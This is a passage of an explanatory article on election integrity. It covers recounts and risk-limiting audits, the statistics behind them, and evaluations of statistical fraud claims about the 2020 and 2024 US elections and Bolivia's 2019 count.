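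In a very close race, suspect votes can outnumber the margin. In 2020 Mariannette Miller-Meeks, a Republican, beat Rita Hart, a Democrat, by 6 votes out of about 394,000 in Iowa's 2nd congressional district. At the rate Iowa found in 2024, when about 1 ballot in 46,000 came from a noncitizen, a race of that size would have about 9 such votes. They would have changed the result only if at least 8 of the 9 had gone to Miller-Meeks. If each was equally likely to go to either candidate, the chance of that was about 2%.

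Illegal votes probably didn't decide the race, but nobody could dismiss them as too few to matter. Ordinary mistakes were a bigger concern. Hart argued that officials had wrongly left out 22 lawful ballots, enough to make her the winner, but she withdrew her challenge in March 2021.

Washington State's 2004 election for governor is the clearest case of illegal votes outnumbering the margin. Christine Gregoire, a Democrat, beat Dino Rossi, a Republican, by 129 votes. In June 2005 a judge found that people had cast 1,678 illegal votes, mostly voters whose felony convictions had cost them the right to vote. By the formula, Gregoire owed her win to those votes if she had received just 54% of them:

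129 ÷ 1,678 = 2s − 1, so s ≈ 0.54

The judge let the result stand because nobody had shown which candidate the illegal voters chose. Rossi's side had estimated this from how each voter's precinct voted, but a precinct's overall vote is a poor guide to how a few unusual residents voted. Nobody knows whether the illegal votes changed who won. Few of these votes seem to have been part of any plan, since many people with old convictions don't know whether they may vote.

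### Recounts

A recount tabulates every ballot in a contest again. Some states recount very close races automatically, and many let a losing candidate ask for a recount. A machine recount can find ballots that workers left out or scanned twice, but it may repeat a programming error. A hand recount can also find the programming error, though tired people make tallying mistakes.

Washington counted its votes for governor three times. Rossi led by 261 after the first count and by 42 after a machine recount, and Gregoire won the hand recount by 129, partly because officials found hundreds of ballots that they had wrongly rejected. Between the first and last counts, the margin shifted by 390 votes out of about 2.8 million, or 0.014%.

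The changes after the 2020 election were about as small. The A-Mark Foundation reports that recounts and reviews increased Biden's margin by 360 votes in Arizona and 87 in Wisconsin and reduced it by 891 in Georgia. Each change was less than 0.02% of the state's presidential votes. Georgia's figure covers the machine recount that followed the hand count. A recount in a large state is therefore unlikely to reverse a lead of more than about a thousand votes unless something went badly wrong in the first count.

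### Audits of a fixed percentage

Recounting every ballot in every contest would be expensive, so most states check a sample. As of 2020, 34 states and the District of Columbia required routine post-election audits by law. Many check a fixed percentage. In California, each county randomly picks 1% of its precincts, counts their ballots by hand, and compares the results with the machine totals.

An audit of a fixed percentage of precincts is often too small for a close local race. Suppose a county has 500 precincts of equal size, and somebody switches a quarter of the votes in 10 of them from one candidate to the other. That moves the county's margin by one percentage point. A random audit of 1% of precincts would cover 5, and the chance that it misses all 10 altered ones is about 90%.

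A 1% sample is much larger than necessary for a lopsided statewide race. When Barack Obama won California in 2008 with 61.1% of the vote, 1% of the 13.7 million ballots was about 137,000. Under the method in Lindeman and Stark (2012), a random sample of about 97 ballots could have confirmed his win.

### How a risk-limiting audit works

A risk-limiting audit sets the amount of checking by the evidence needed. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop early, and so leave the result alone, when the reported winner actually lost. The steps are these:

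1. Officials check that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, and write a manifest that lists every container and how many ballots it holds.
2. They choose a risk limit, usually 5% or 10%.
3. They roll dice in public and feed the numbers into a published formula that picks the ballots, so anyone can repeat the selection. Georgia used 20 ten-sided dice in November 2026, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election 2026* (2026).
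4. People find the chosen ballots and read them by eye.
5. If the sample is strong enough evidence for the reported winner, the audit stops. If not, they draw more ballots, and keep going to a full hand count if necessary. The hand count then replaces the reported result.

A risk-limiting audit can change the reported result only through a full hand count, so it can't overturn a correct outcome if that count is accurate. With a 10% risk limit, it has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether the cause was a bug, a broken scanner or fraud.

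### Ballot polling

The simplest version needs nothing from the voting machines except who reportedly won. Lindeman and Stark give a rule for a candidate reported to have more than half the valid votes. Let w be that reported share and t a small allowance for error, such as 1 percentage point. A running score T starts at 1, and each valid vote in the sample changes it:

vote for the reported winner: multiply T by 2(w − t)

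vote for anyone else: multiply T by 2(1 − (w − t))

The audit stops and confirms the result when T passes 9.9. If T falls below 0.011, officials count everything by hand.

With a reported share of 60%, each vote for the winner multiplies T by 1.18 and each other vote multiplies it by 0.82. If the race was really a tie, T tends to shrink, because one vote for the winner and one other vote together multiply it by 0.97. If the winner really has 60%, ten typical ballots, six for the winner and four for others, raise T by about 22%. If the first fourteen ballots were all for the winner, T would reach 10.15 and the audit would end.

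T is a likelihood ratio, like those used for witnesses and videos, that compares a race in which the winner has 59% of the vote with a tied race. Unlike the witness accounts and videos, the ballots are drawn at random, so the audit doesn't have to guess how they were selected.

The number of ballots an audit must check depends partly on luck, much more on the margin, and hardly at all on how many people voted. Lindeman and Stark expect an average of 120 ballots when the winner has 60% of the vote, 480 at 55%, and 3,860 at 52%. In *BRAVO*, Lindeman, Stark and Yates describe a closely related rule that would need a median of 307 ballots per contest across 255 state-level presidential contests.

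### Ballot comparison

A comparison audit needs more data than a ballot-polling audit but fewer ballots. The voting system must export a record of how it read each ballot, and auditors must be able to match each record to its paper ballot. Auditors first check that the records add up to the reported totals, then draw ballots at random and compare each with its record.

An error that helped the reported winner is an overstatement. It counts as one vote if, say, the machine missed a mark for the loser, and as two votes if the machine gave the winner a vote that belonged to the loser. An understatement is an error that hurt the winner. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit lets the audit stop after n ballots if

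n ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(o₁ + 5o₂ − 0.6u₁ − 4.4u₂)) ÷ m

Here o₁ and o₂ are the numbers of one-vote and two-vote overstatements found, u₁ and u₂ are the same counts for understatements, and m is the margin in votes divided by the number of ballots cast.

Dividing 4.8 by the margin gives a sample large enough to keep the chance of missing a false win just under the 10% limit. To invent a 10% margin, the machines must have wrongly given the winner at least 5% of all ballots, since each switched vote changes the margin by two votes. A random sample of 48 ballots would miss all of these about 8.5% of the time (0.95^48). For a 1% margin, at least 0.5% of ballots must be wrong, and a sample of 480 would miss them all about 9% of the time.

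The table compares the two methods at a 10% risk limit. The ballot-polling figures are from Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues (2020), in *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits*, who calculated them for the BRAVO rule. (Lindeman and Stark's own rule, with its 1-point allowance, can't handle a margin as narrow as 1%.)

| Ballots to examine | Margin of 10% | Margin of 1% |
|---|---|---|
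| Ballot polling, average | about 470 | about 46,000 |
| Ballot polling, median | 332 | about 32,600 |
| Comparison, no errors found | 48 | 480 |
| Comparison, one one-vote overstatement | 62 | 620 |
| Comparison, one two-vote overstatement | 118 | 1,180 |

If the margin is a tenth as large, a comparison audit has to check 10 times as many ballots, and a ballot-polling audit about 100 times as many. Ballot polling has to distinguish a small lead from random sampling variation, while a comparison audit only has to show that errors are rare.

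Ballot polling becomes impractical at the narrowest margins. Zagórski and colleagues calculated how many ballots officials would have had to draw for a 90% chance of finishing an audit of the 2016 presidential election in one round. In Michigan, which Trump won by about a quarter of a point, the BRAVO rule required 2.6 million ballots. Their own method cut this to 1.3 million, but with a sample that large a state might as well count every ballot.

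Merced, California, showed in 2011 that a comparison audit can work even with old equipment. The voting system couldn't report how it had read each ballot, so the county scanned all 7,120 ballots. A graduate student's software then read the images and found the same winners as the voting system. The county posted the software's readings online before the audit started. The margin in the race for mayor was 192 votes, or 2.7%. Auditors compared 198 randomly chosen ballots with the software's readings, and all of them matched.

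In some states, officials instead pick whole boxes or scanner batches at random, count them by hand and compare the totals with the machine's. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) notes that this method needs more ballots and is open to hand-counting errors, but requires only a total for each batch. Georgia's audits are large because it uses this method. According to Stark (2023), its 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while a newer method of comparing single cards would have needed about 1,300.

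### How far a passed audit should move a skeptic

The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will pass a wrong result. It is not the chance that the result is wrong, which also depends on how likely a wrong result was before the audit. A correct result will almost always pass, so passing an audit with a 10% limit has a likelihood ratio of at most about 0.1 for a wrong result versus a correct one.

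Take the voter whose candidate's surprising defeat had raised her estimate of rigging to 49%. If a proper audit at a 10% limit then confirms the result, her estimate should fall to 9% or less:

49/51 × 0.1 ≈ 0.096, a probability of about 9%

If someone thought there was a 50% chance that the reported winner had really lost, an audit confirming the result under Georgia's 5% risk limit would bring that chance below 5%. For someone who started at 1 in 10,000, the audit would make little practical difference. The calculation covers only the kinds of rigging that a hand count of the ballots would reveal, so it gives neither person a reason to change their suspicion of other kinds.

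### What audits have found

Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count*, collected all available audits that retabulated votes from the 2020 election. These covered 71.7 million individual votes, counting all contests, in 856 local governments across 27 states. The audits included about 6.2% of Trump's votes and 6.9% of Biden's, and they changed the net presidential vote by about 0.007%. By comparison, Biden won Georgia, his closest state, by 0.24%.

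Dolan (2025) reports in *New research shows 2020 U.S. vote counts were extraordinarily accurate* that 62% of the 2,317 candidates in the data had no change in their totals. The largest county shift toward Trump was about 0.65%, or about seven votes, in Butte County, Idaho, where the audit covered just over 1,100 votes. Officials blamed the way they had stored ballots.

The sample is narrower than the figure of 71.7 million votes makes it seem. The audits covered roughly 10 million votes for Trump and Biden, and Georgia's full hand count covered about 4.9 million, so Georgia probably supplied almost half of them. The other states are those whose audits produced usable published results, and states with poor records are more likely to be missing. Even so, if machines had been switching votes by whole percentage points in many places, some of these 856 audits should have found it.

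Georgia ran 20 risk-limiting audits after the November 2026 midterms, up from two, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia's secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026). They covered every statewide and congressional race. County workers counted more than a million ballots by hand, and the state announced that the results matched in 99.98% of "vote opportunities" (roughly, one contest on one ballot), according to The Atlanta Focal's *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026). If every mismatch had been a vote switched to the winner, the margin would have been off by 0.04 percentage points, which would matter only in a race decided by about 2,000 votes or fewer out of 5 million.

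Some mismatches between hand and machine counts are surely human error. In Georgia's audit of the 2024 presidential race, 381 of 442 batches matched the machine count exactly, and the state attributed the other 61 to normal hand-counting error (Georgia Secretary of State, *Georgia's 2024 Statewide Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Voting System Accuracy*, 2024). That explanation is plausible, but the state could confirm it by recounting those batches. Colorado's 2026 audit found no discrepancies, according to The Denver Focal's *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

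### What a hand count of the paper can't catch

An audit tests whether officials counted the ballots correctly, but it can't show whether the people who cast them were eligible. Once a ballot is out of its envelope, nothing on it shows whether the voter was a citizen or whether a campaign worker filled it in. Even a perfect audit would have left all 1,678 of Washington's illegal votes in the count.

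The audited ballots must also be the ones that voters cast. Lindeman and Stark warn that without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots, an audit "might be mere theater." Appel and Stark (2020) say officials should find the true winner and give the public convincing evidence of it. This requires paper ballots that voters have verified, secure storage until the audit, and a suitable check of the outcome against those ballots.

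Ballots printed by a touchscreen machine are harder to audit. If the machine prints the wrong name and the voter doesn't notice, every later count of that paper will include the wrong vote. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* argues that most voters don't check the printout, and that when one does report an error, nobody can tell whether the voter or the machine made it. An audit of such printouts can confirm that the scanners read them properly, but it can't confirm what voters chose.

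Passing an audit in one contest also provides no evidence about other contests on the same ballot. Georgia's 20 audits left out local races, but according to the Justice Department's handbook, the risk of fraud is greatest in closely fought local contests.

### Criticism of the audits, and replies

Philip Stark, the statistician who invented risk-limiting audits, is one of the harshest critics of how states use them. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, has said that the 2020 hand count and machine recount proved the reported result accurate. Stark (2024), in *When Audits and Recounts Distract from Election Integrity*, replied that there is no evidence either that the outcome was wrong or that it was right. He pointed out that the counts gave different ballot totals, that the first count included some Fulton County ballots at least twice, and that most voters had marked their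 ballots on touchscreen machines.

Georgia's 2020 audit was arguably about as thorough as a count of the available paper could be. *The Georgia 2020 General Election Audit*, by VotingWorks, which helped the state run it, explains that the audit became a full hand count instead of a sample because the margin was tight. All three counts found that Biden won, and his lead of about 12,000 votes changed by only hundreds. Double-scanning ballots is a procedural failure, but it could have changed the winner only if thousands of ballots were affected and nearly all of them favored Biden.

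Stark's point about the touchscreens is harder to answer. To create Biden's entire lead, the machines would have had to print his name in place of Trump's on about 6,000 ballots. If 1 in 10 of the affected voters had noticed and complained, there would have been 600 complaints across more than 2,000 polling places, few enough for poll workers to dismiss as voters' mistakes. Nobody has produced evidence that this happened, and it would have required tampering with many machines. But the lack of evidence is weak reassurance because the paper ballots could not have revealed the problem. Letting most in-person voters mark ballots by hand would largely remove this risk.

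People suspicious of Trump's 2024 victory have raised similar doubts. Free Speech For People (2025), a legal advocacy group, examined audits of that election in seven swing states and found that most were poor evidence for the outcome. CTVotersCount's *New report faults post election audits in swing states* excerpts the group's complaints, including that Michigan audits months after the election, when officials have already certified the result. An audit that late can show that the wrong candidate was declared the winner, but the result is hard to reverse by then. The group also noted that Trump allies had obtained copies of voting software in 2021 and 2022.

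Free Speech For People acknowledges in *New report finds post-election audits in most swing states provide scant evidence* that there are no verified cases of anyone changing American vote counts by hacking the voting system. A weak audit has a likelihood ratio near 1, so it should barely change a reader's confidence in the result and shouldn't make the result seem more likely to be false.

The Election Truth Alliance, which looks for anomalies in US voting data, argued in the Free Press that American elections are no longer secure and that independent validation is the only remedy. Much of what it wants is already possible where officials publish enough information. According to Verified Voting, outsiders can verify a risk-limiting audit if officials disclose the dice rolls, the formulas and, for a comparison audit, the machine's records for the audited ballots or batches, and let observers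 see each ballot. Outsiders who can repeat the selection and the arithmetic don't have to trust the officials' announcement, but they still have to trust that the ballots were kept safe before the audit.

It is unclear how many states meet that standard. MIT Election Lab (2023) described the research on audits as thin, the standards as at an early stage, and most implementation as undocumented. The Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) reports that there is still no national auditing standard. When a state says it audited its results, it therefore helps to know which contests the audit covered, whether people read the paper ballots by eye, and whether the state would have had to count every ballot if the sample hadn't supported the reported result.

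## Looking for traces of large-scale fraud in the totals

A hand count tests whether officials counted the paper ballots correctly. Anyone can also check the published totals for signs of fraud, without access to the ballots. If a reported incident had happened thousands of times, it should have affected the returns. Machines that switched votes would make one candidate do worse in the counties that use them than in similar counties that don't. Ballot stuffing, or adding ballots that no voter cast, would raise turnout in the precincts where it happened.

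Vote totals can reveal massive or clumsy fraud, but they can't rule out fraud that is small and careful. Switching about 6,000 votes could have created Biden's lead in Georgia, an average of fewer than 40 in each of the state's 159 counties. Support for a party often shifts by several points between elections for ordinary reasons, which could hide a change that small.

### Two questions about an odd result

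Eggers, Garro and Grimmer (2021), in *No evidence for systematic voter fraud*, examined the most widely shared statistical claims about the 2020 election. For each, they asked whether the supposed oddity was real and, if so, whether it would be surprising in a fair election.

In December 2020, for example, the radio host Charlie Kirk found it hard to believe that Biden had won a record number of votes with a record-low 477 counties. Biden actually won 537 counties. He did win a record number of votes with relatively few counties, but that wasn't surprising, because Democratic voters are concentrated in populous counties. Hillary Clinton had won slightly smaller shares of both the votes and the counties in 2016.

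Answering the second question requires knowing what fair elections usually look like. In the discussion below the blog post *Justin Grimmer vs. the Hoover Institution commenters*, Justin Grimmer wrote that nobody can call a result anomalous without a null distribution, meaning the range of results to expect if nothing unusual happened.

A surprising result is evidence of fraud only if it would be more likely with fraud than without it. The first two questions concern how likely the result would be without fraud, which is the bottom half of the likelihood ratio. The comparison also requires the top half, which is how likely the result would be with fraud.

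### Dominion machines

Trump's lawyers alleged that machines made by Dominion Voting Systems had switched votes to Biden. An anonymous analysis seemed to support this claim. Citing it, The Epoch Times reported that Biden had received 5.6% more votes than he should have in counties with certain machines.

Eggers and his co-authors compared Biden's vote share in counties that used Dominion voting machines with his share elsewhere, across 3,111 counties. They then repeated the comparison while allowing for other differences between the counties.

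| What the comparison allows for | Biden's share in Dominion counties, compared with others | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 points higher | 1.0 |
| Clinton's share in 2016 | 0.2 points lower | 0.2 |
| Clinton's share, and whether the state used any Dominion machines | 0.9 points lower | 0.2 |
| Clinton's share, and differences between states | 0.6 points lower | 0.3 |

Biden did no better than expected where officials used Dominion machines and, if anything, did slightly worse. This doesn't mean that the machines favored Trump, because counties choose their equipment, and those that choose the same supplier may resemble one another in ways the comparison missed. For the same reason, a small advantage for Biden would have been weak evidence that the machines favored him. Eggers and colleagues point out that pro-Trump fraud on other companies' machines could also have produced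 such an advantage.

The test would easily have detected a 5-point effect across all Dominion counties, but not tampering in one or two of them. The hand count in Georgia, which uses Dominion machines, is therefore better evidence about that state.

### Turnout where Republicans alleged fraud

The economist John Lott argued that turnout in 2020 was suspiciously high in 19 counties where Republicans had alleged fraud, most of them Democratic strongholds. He estimated the unexplained increase at 1.26% to 2.42%, or 150,000 to 289,000 votes.

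Lott compared these 19 counties with the others in the same six swing states and with every county in Florida, Ohio and North Carolina. Turnout had risen less in those three states, which lowered the average for the comparison group. Suppose turnout rose by 7 points in every county of the six states and by 4 points in every county of the other three. If half of the comparison counties came from each set of states, their average increase would be 5.5 points. The 19 counties would then seem to have 1.5 points of unexplained turnout, although their turnout rose by the same amount as in the rest of the six states.

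The unexplained turnout fell to about zero when Eggers and his co-authors left out the three extra states. It also disappeared when they kept those states but allowed each state its own trend.

### Bellwether counties

Nineteen counties had voted for the winner of every presidential election from 1980 to 2016. Biden won only one of them, and Trump cited this at a rally in Georgia.

The fact was correct this time. But only 63 counties switched from Trump to Biden, and many of the 19 had voted heavily for Trump in 2016. Among 19 counties with the same 2016 results, Biden would be expected to win about 1.65, and he would win one or none about half the time.

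A county's long record of picking winners also does little to predict its next vote. If counties sided with the winner by coin toss, each would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect record over ten elections, so about three of the 3,111 would have one. Real counties tend to move with the country, so it isn't surprising that 19 did. In the elections since 1996, bellwethers did better than other counties with similar previous results only once.

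It is also unclear how fraud in his favor would have made Biden lose these counties. Forged ballots in Philadelphia wouldn't change the result in a rural county in another state, and forged ballots in the bellwether counties would presumably have helped him.

### Searching after the fact

The bellwethers illustrate a general problem with looking for oddities once the results are in. Suppose an oddity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in any particular county in a fair election. Among 3,000 counties, we would expect three:

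3,000 counties × 1/1,000 = 3 odd counties

If an analyst checks 3,000 counties for a result that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring in each without fraud, the chance of finding at least one is about 95%. If she then publishes only that county, she can truthfully write that its result had a 1 in 1,000 chance. If she checks 20 unrelated features of each county, such as turnout, rejected ballots and votes for minor parties, she can expect about 60 such results.

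One remedy is to require stronger evidence when the search was wide. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 3,000 counties below 5%, the test would have to flag a county only when a result that extreme had less than about a 1 in 60,000 probability of arising by chance. A better remedy is to choose the test before looking at the data, or to repeat it on data that played no part in choosing it.

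Analysts can also try several comparison groups and statistical adjustments and report the one with the most striking result, which statisticians call p-hacking. Eggers and his co-authors concluded that p-hacking and careless data analysis explained the 5.6% figure for Dominion counties. Readers can rarely see the discarded versions, but they can check whether the result holds under a few equally reasonable choices.

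Another useful check is to run the same test on undisputed elections. In a lawsuit over the 2020 result, the Texas attorney general cited a calculation that Biden had a one in a quadrillion chance of winning legitimately. The calculation tested whether Biden and Clinton had the same expected number of votes in a state. When Eggers and his co-authors applied this test to pairs of elections going back to 1960, it rejected the assumption of equal support in 1,488 of 1,498 cases. Rejecting that assumption for 2020 therefore shows only that support changed between elections, as it usually does.

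Shiva Ayyadurai's video about Michigan, which had more than a million views, failed a similar check. In each precinct, he compared voters who ticked one box for a whole party with voters who chose candidates individually. Where Trump did best among the first group, he tended to do less well among the second, which Ayyadurai took as a sign of vote switching. But when two measures of the same thing are imperfect, an extreme value on one usually comes with a less extreme value on the other, an effect called regression to the mean. The same pattern appeared in 32 of 35 Alabama counties in 2008, when nobody suspected fraud.

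### Why a lead can change late in the count

Officials don't count ballots in random order, so early results can differ greatly from final ones. Suppose 6,000 people vote in person, 60% of them for the Republican, and 4,000 vote by mail, 70% of them for the Democrat.

| Order of counting | First result | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| In-person votes first | Republican ahead by 1,200 | Democrat wins by 400 |
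| Mail votes first | Democrat ahead by 1,600 | Democrat wins by 400 |

Nobody has cheated in either case, and the ballots are identical. But in the first case the Republican leads until the mail ballots come in.

Late-counted votes changed the lead in both directions in 2020. Pennsylvania doesn't let officials start processing mail ballots until Election Day, and Biden overtook Trump there 61 hours after the polls closed. North Carolina counts mail ballots in advance, so Biden led 90 minutes after the polls closed and then lost the state. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2022), in *Do shifts in late-counted votes signal fraud?*, call the belief that an early lead should last unless somebody cheats the "early-count mirage."

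The order in which ballots are counted can shift the totals in one direction and then the other. In Peru's 2021 runoff, the count moved left as rural votes came in. It then moved right in the last 3%, because votes from Peruvians abroad lean right and arrive late, by diplomatic pouch to the capital.

Unfinished totals can also mislead people about earlier elections. The Center for an Informed Public's *Rapid Research Memo November 8* (2024) reported that right-wing communities began claiming on the night of the 2024 election that the national popular vote proved the 2020 election had been rigged. Officials were still counting millions of ballots at the time.

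### Bolivia's interrupted count

A consequential dispute over late votes followed Bolivia's presidential election of October 2019. President Evo Morales needed to lead the runner-up by at least 10 points to avoid a second round. On election night, with about 84% of the preliminary count done, he led by 7.87 points. The authorities then published nothing for almost a day. When they resumed, his lead was 10.15 points.

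The Organization of American States (OAS), which had observers in Bolivia, expressed "deep concern and surprise" at the change. After the OAS released its preliminary audit report in November, the military asked Morales to resign, and he fled to Mexico. The final report described a massive, unexplainable surge in the last 5% of the count.

Idrobo and his co-authors argued that observers should have expected Morales to gain as the count went on. Bolivia randomly picks each table's ballot counters from its voters, so tables with less-educated voters tend to have less-educated counters, who take a little longer. Less-educated voters also favored Morales. A short delay matters because nearly all tables report within a few hours. At the busiest time, a table that took ten minutes longer would fall from the 36th to the 46th percentile in the reporting order. The trend toward Morales became much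 flatter once the researchers allowed for education, region and how rural the area was.

The interruption also explains a sudden jump in Morales's share. Poll workers sent in a photograph of each table's results, and officials in a central office verified the waiting photographs in random order. On election night the verification stopped while photographs kept arriving. Suppose there are 100 photographs, and Morales's share rises steadily from 10% in the first to 60% in the last. If officials verify the first 50 in order, his share in the 50th is about 35%. If they then pick at random from the other 50, his share in the next one averages about 48%. His share jumps by about 13 points at the pause, even though nobody has changed a vote.

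In *On Unfounded Claims of Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez (2024) applied the two questions to the main claims about the count.

| Claim | Is it a fact? | Would it be surprising in a fair count? |
|---|---|---|
| Morales's share jumped when verification resumed after the pause (OAS, preliminary report) | Yes | No, because officials were taking the waiting photographs in random order |
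| It jumped when officials had verified 95% of the preliminary count (OAS, final report) | No, an unsuitable way of fitting the line created the jump | |
| It climbed sharply in the last 5% of the official count (OAS, final report) | No, the analyst had sorted the times alphabetically, so 7:01 p.m. followed 7:01 a.m. | |
| It jumped when 95% of tables had sent in their results (Escobari and Hoover) | Yes | No, because results from a 2016 referendum jump at the same point |

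The economists who made the last claim had argued in Escobari and Hoover (2020), *Evo Morales and Electoral Fraud in Bolivia*, that fraud raised Morales's vote by a statistically significant amount. They treated the 2016 referendum as a fraud-free comparison, so finding the same jump there undermines their interpretation of the jump. There was also no obvious reason to look at 95% rather than, say, 91%. Good Authority's *Yes, Bolivia's 2019 election was problematic. Here's why* defends the OAS and says the late break in the count "strains credulity."

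None of this shows that the election was clean. The OAS report raised other concerns, and Idrobo and his co-authors say that they have not ruled out fraud. They conclude only that a fair count could have produced the trends people cited as proof.

### Suspicion of a late winner

A late change of lead makes people suspicious even when they have no stake in the election. Vaz, Ingendahl and colleagues ran seven studies with American and British adults (*Stop the Count!*, 2025). Participants watched a running vote count for two candidates. The final result was always the same, but in one version the winner led early and in the other he trailed until near the end.

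Petrova (2025) describes each study in *A common cognitive bias is fueling distrust in election outcomes*. The first three used an invented school election. Participants who saw the winner trail for most of the count thought the loser was the better candidate and were more likely to believe rumors of rigging. The fourth study presented the 2020 count in Georgia as an election in Eastern Europe. Participants saw the count either in its true order or in reverse order, in which the winner led throughout.

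Transparent Replications' *Report #14* repeated the fourth study with 364 people and got nearly the same results. The table shows how much more suspicious people were after a late lead than after an early one, on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Question | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it that somebody manipulated the count? | 1.04 points higher | 1.14 points higher |
| How likely is it that the wrong candidate won? | 1.31 points higher | 1.41 points higher |

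Some of this suspicion may be reasonable. Someone who assumes that ballots arrive in random order should be surprised if a candidate trails for 90% of the count and then wins. The participants in the fourth study had no way of knowing why the order mattered. The sixth study is more informative because some participants learned why the lead had changed. The explanation reduced their suspicion but didn't eliminate it.

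In the seventh study, Democrats and Republicans were told that they were watching the 2020 race between Biden and Trump. Members of each party were more inclined to suspect fraud in favor of the other side. But members of both parties were more likely to suspect manipulation for Biden when he took the lead late than when he led from the start. Partisan expectations like those discussed earlier add to the effect of the order in which votes are counted.

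Officials could avoid part of the problem by counting mail ballots earlier, as Vaz suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Unconscious Cognitive Processes May Fuel Election Fraud Beliefs*. This would produce misleading leads less often, though it would not remove the bias. Withholding all results until the end would avoid any late change of lead, but the silence in Bolivia shows that a lack of news can also make people suspicious.

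### What election forensics can detect

Election forensics is the search for signs of fraud in election returns. It can work well when the fraud is large, and ballot stuffing is the easiest kind to detect. Suppose 500 of a precinct's 1,000 registered voters vote, split evenly between the ruling party and its opponents. If someone then adds ballots for the ruling party, both turnout and the party's share of the vote rise.

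| Ballots added | Turnout | Ruling party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 70% | 64% |
| 400 | 90% | 72% |

Each ballot stuffed for the ruling party raises both turnout and the party's share of the vote. If we plot every precinct in a country by these two numbers, a fair election usually gives a roughly round cluster. Ballot stuffing stretches the cluster toward the corner where both numbers reach 100%. Officials who invent a result tend to create a separate cluster in that corner.

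Peter Klimek and his colleagues built a statistical model on this idea in 2012. They found the single cluster in several democracies. In Russia's 2011 parliamentary and 2012 presidential elections, the cluster stretched toward high turnout and high support for the winner, and there was a second cluster near 100% on both. A large number of precincts where almost everyone votes for the same party is hard to explain by ordinary politics.

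Forensic tests are more convincing when somebody has already alleged a particular kind of fraud. *Forensic analysis of Turkish elections in 2017–2018* (Klimek, Jiménez and colleagues, 2018) examined a constitutional referendum after people had accused the state of coercing "No" supporters and questioned the validity of unstamped ballots. Because of those allegations, the researchers could look for specific traces rather than for any oddity.

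But turnout and vote share can also be correlated in honest elections. Suppose that 80% of Republicans and 70% of Democrats vote in every precinct. In a precinct with 300 Republicans and 700 Democrats, turnout is 73% and the Republican share is 33%. In a precinct with 700 Republicans and 300 Democrats, turnout is 77% and the Republican share is 73%. Republicans do better where turnout is higher, but only because they vote at a higher rate than Democrats.

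### Benford's law

Some people look for fraud in the digits of vote totals. In many large collections of numbers, such as the populations of towns, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. This pattern is called Benford's law. After the 2020 election, some people noticed that Biden's precinct totals in some cities didn't follow it and concluded that somebody had made up the numbers.

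Benford's law works for numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, such as from tens to tens of thousands, but precincts are drawn to be of similar size. If every precinct in a city has between 600 and 900 votes, a candidate who gets 60% in each will have totals between 360 and 540, which all begin with 3, 4 or 5. An opponent who gets 20% in each will have totals between 120 and 180, which all begin with 1. Neither set of totals follows Benford's law, but that isn't a sign of fraud.

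Walter Mebane, a political scientist at the University of Michigan who has spent decades on election forensics, wrote in 2020 that the first digits of precinct counts are not useful for diagnosing fraud. Tests based on second digits are less obviously flawed, but researchers dispute them too.

### Claims that someone manipulated the 2024 count

After Trump won in 2024, some of his opponents made similar statistical arguments. A popular Reddit post alleged that Republicans had switched early votes in Clark County, Nevada, citing the very high share of Trump votes on some tabulators (the machines that count ballots). The Election Truth Alliance's *Analysis of 2024 Election Results in Clark County Indicates Manipulation* (2025) compared patterns there to those in Russia and the country of Georgia.

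The Nevada Independent's *Analysis undermines claims that GOP switched votes to Trump in Nevada* traced where the ballots came from. Of the 964 tabulators, 27 had at least 75% Trump votes, nearly 10,000 in all. Almost all of those votes were from 60 precincts in heavily Republican areas, where three times as many Republicans as Democrats voted early.

The Reddit post also called it suspicious that irregularities emerged only on the machines that had processed the most ballots. But results from larger groups of ballots are more uniform. If 60% of voters in an area choose Trump, his share will typically differ from 60% by about 7 points on a machine with 50 ballots and by about 1.4 points on a machine with 1,250. The busiest machines will therefore bunch together near 60%, which can look like interference to someone who expects them to vary as much as the less busy machines. The Nevada Independent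 found that the busiest 20 machines drew their ballots mainly from areas where more Republicans than Democrats had voted early.

The Election Truth Alliance later made a similar claim about Wayne County, Michigan, where Republicans did better in precincts with higher turnout, except in Detroit. According to Daily Press' *Disputed data, familiar claims* (2026), township clerk Michael Siegrist thought frustration over Gaza had kept Democrats at home in a county with many Arab American voters. Grimmer said people had used an almost identical chart of the same county in 2020 to allege fraud against Trump.

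The claim about Pennsylvania attracted more attention because Mebane seemed to support it. His model, eforensics, resembles Klimek's. It assumes that a party gains fraudulent votes by taking them from opponents or by counting people who didn't vote as having voted for it. It then classifies precincts as having no fraud, some fraud or extreme fraud. In a 2025 working paper, Mebane estimated that the potentially fraudulent votes in Pennsylvania exceeded Trump's margin of victory. The Election Truth Alliance announced this as confirmation of its own findings.

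For *His model was built to detect voter fraud*, Walker and Huseman (2026) asked ten experts on elections and statistics about the model, and all doubted it could accurately detect fraud in American elections. Grimmer, Marc Meredith and Michael Alvarez tried it on simulated elections with no fraud, and it reported about as much fraud as it had for Pennsylvania. Meredith thinks the model flags any precinct with both unusually high turnout and unusually strong support for the winner. Republicans had turned out at higher rates than Democrats in nearly every Pennsylvania county.

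Mebane replied that the simulation result was no surprise, because an election simulated without intentional fraud can still contain heavy mobilization, which his model may count as fraud. He describes the model fairly, but in doing so he concedes the critics' main point. Readers will take "fraud" to mean crimes, but Mebane's category can include a successful get-out-the-vote campaign. He also acknowledged in his paper that most or almost all of one category of suspect votes might be false positives, and his most conservative estimate was well below Trump's margin.

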